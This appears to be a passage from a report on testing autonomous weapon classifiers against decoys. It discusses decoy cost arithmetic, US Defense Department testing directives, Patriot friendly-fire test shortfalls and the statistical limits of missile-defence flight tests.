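The cheapest decoys need the most testing. A classifier probably does reject a crude $100 dummy more reliably than a detailed inflatable, but the tester has to show that the difference is large enough to offset the greater number of dummies the enemy can buy. Transport and labour help the shooter by adding to the price of each decoy. If each $100 dummy costs another $900 to put in place, an enemy with a decoy budget of $100,000 per tank can afford only 100 per tank.

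The budget is an estimate, and mass production can lower the price of decoys. More seriously, the enemy can raise the ratio of decoys to real tanks without buying anything, by hiding or withdrawing its tanks. If it leaves only decoys in view, every shot is wasted and precision is zero, whatever the decoys cost.

A limit on wasted missiles avoids this problem. If the enemy has $10 million and its decoys cost $1,000 each, it can field 10,000 of them. If the shooter examines each decoy once, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, and fires one missile at each flagged object, it wastes about ten missiles on average, whether there are 100 real tanks or none. An army that mainly wants to protect its missile stocks may find this limit more useful than a claim about precision.

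### What American guidance requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets out American policy on these weapons. It covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It requires testing to provide enough confidence that they will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", which would include decoys.

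Many autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. A modified version needs new approval if the expected countermeasures differ substantially from those covered by the original review. So the approval, like the claim above, has limits, but officials have to judge what counts as a substantial difference. For weapons already in service, the directive requires monitoring to identify when changes in the operating environment call for more tests. A new enemy decoy could be such a change.

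Operator-supervised systems that defend bases against saturation attacks do not need the senior approval. An air defence system facing hundreds of decoy drones could therefore be exempt from it, but would still have to be tested.

The directive may have changed recently. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Directives*, still showed the January 2023 version in mid-August.

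*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), from the Department of Defense, gives more detailed rules for operational tests. Every test strategy must include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall (the detection rate). Testers must keep a set of data that they never share with the developers. This data must be "operationally representative" and draw on existing scenarios, such as those that defence planners use, but also include examples unlike the training data. The manual also requires tests of *evasion* (deliberate attempts to deceive the system) and a plan for detecting changes in conditions after fielding.

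These rules would let a tester do most of what this section describes. But the manual does not mention decoys, set a ratio of fakes to real targets or ask for false-alarm rates by type. Two teams that both followed the manual would report very different precision for the same classifier if one built its representative dataset from a planning scenario with two fakes per target and the other used a scenario with 20.

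A Department of Defense (2025) guidebook on developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still building the system, separates average from worst-case performance. Testers can often measure the average with a planned set of conditions. They have to assume that performance changes smoothly between those conditions, but a machine-learning model may react sharply to a small change. The guidebook recommends finding the worst cases by *red-teaming*, in which testers search for inputs that make the system fail.

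Testing against decoys requires both red-teaming and repeated trials. A red team might discover that a certain paint pattern on an inflatable fools the classifier, but this does not show how often ordinary inflatables fool it. Repeated trials measure that rate, but only for the types of decoy on the tester's list. Testers can add the red team's discoveries to the list and then measure how often each one works.

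According to the guidebook, reviewers must also see evidence before fielding that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly. Quick reprogramming could limit the damage from a decoy nobody anticipated, but the new version would need new trials before anyone could make the same claim about it. A companion guidebook from the Department of Defense (2025) covers autonomous systems.

### Friendly aircraft in Patriot tests

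The Pentagon's test office has long recognised that the number and mix of objects matter. Two years after Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq, the office reviewed the current year's tests in *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*. Each of the five flight tests had involved only one or two targets. The office wrote that to evaluate a whole battalion, the Army needed simulators that could load the system with "tactically representative types and numbers of targets - including friendly aircraft".

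These simulators feed artificial targets to real Patriot equipment. Live flights could not replace them because too many would be needed. In Iraq, Patriots mistakenly shot down roughly one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties. By the rule of three, showing with 95 percent confidence that an improved system had a lower rate would take about 60,000 independent friendly flights without a mistaken engagement.

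The office recommended buying one or two more simulators as soon as possible. It also wanted the Army to test Patriot in joint and coalition exercises with large numbers of different aircraft types. Eight years later, DOT&E's *Patriot*, the same office's report for fiscal year 2013, listed those exercises among seven earlier recommendations the Army had not yet met.

Another of the seven was to launch targets without announcing them, at any point within a long period. A crew that knows a missile is coming in the next few minutes has good reason to believe that whatever appears on its screen is the missile. In war it may wait for weeks and see thousands of friendly aircraft first, so its detection and false-alarm rates could both differ from those measured in the test.

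Some tests did include objects other than targets. In October 2012, Patriot destroyed a ballistic missile and a cruise missile amid debris from another system's interception. In April 2013, a Patriot missile destroyed its target, and a backup missile then hit the debris. The second hit shows that a successful shot can create clutter, though it was not necessarily a classification error, since the crew was firing several missiles at one target.

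### Decoys in missile-defence flight tests

The Pentagon's testing office says Ground-based Midcourse Defense can stop a small number of missiles that use simple countermeasures. The statement limits the size of the attack and the type of decoy, but it gives no decoy ratio or false-alarm rate.

The flight tests could not precisely establish either the detection rate or the false-alarm rate. Even if all 20 tests up to 2024 had included one realistic decoy each and the system had rejected every one, the false-alarm rate could have been as high as 14 percent. With a detection rate of 98 percent and ten decoys per warhead, precision could then be as low as 41 percent.

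The testers programmed the interceptor in advance to tell the decoys from the warhead, so even a long run of successes would show only that it can reject decoys whose appearance is already known. An enemy's warhead hidden in a balloon would be a different type of target and would need its own trials.

CSIS reported that a single test flight could cost $100 million by 1991. At that price, 300 flights with one decoy each, enough to show a false-alarm rate below 1 percent, would cost $30 billion. Ten decoys on each missile would provide 300 decoys in 30 flights, but those on the same flight would face the same sensors in the same conditions, so they would not count as independent trials.
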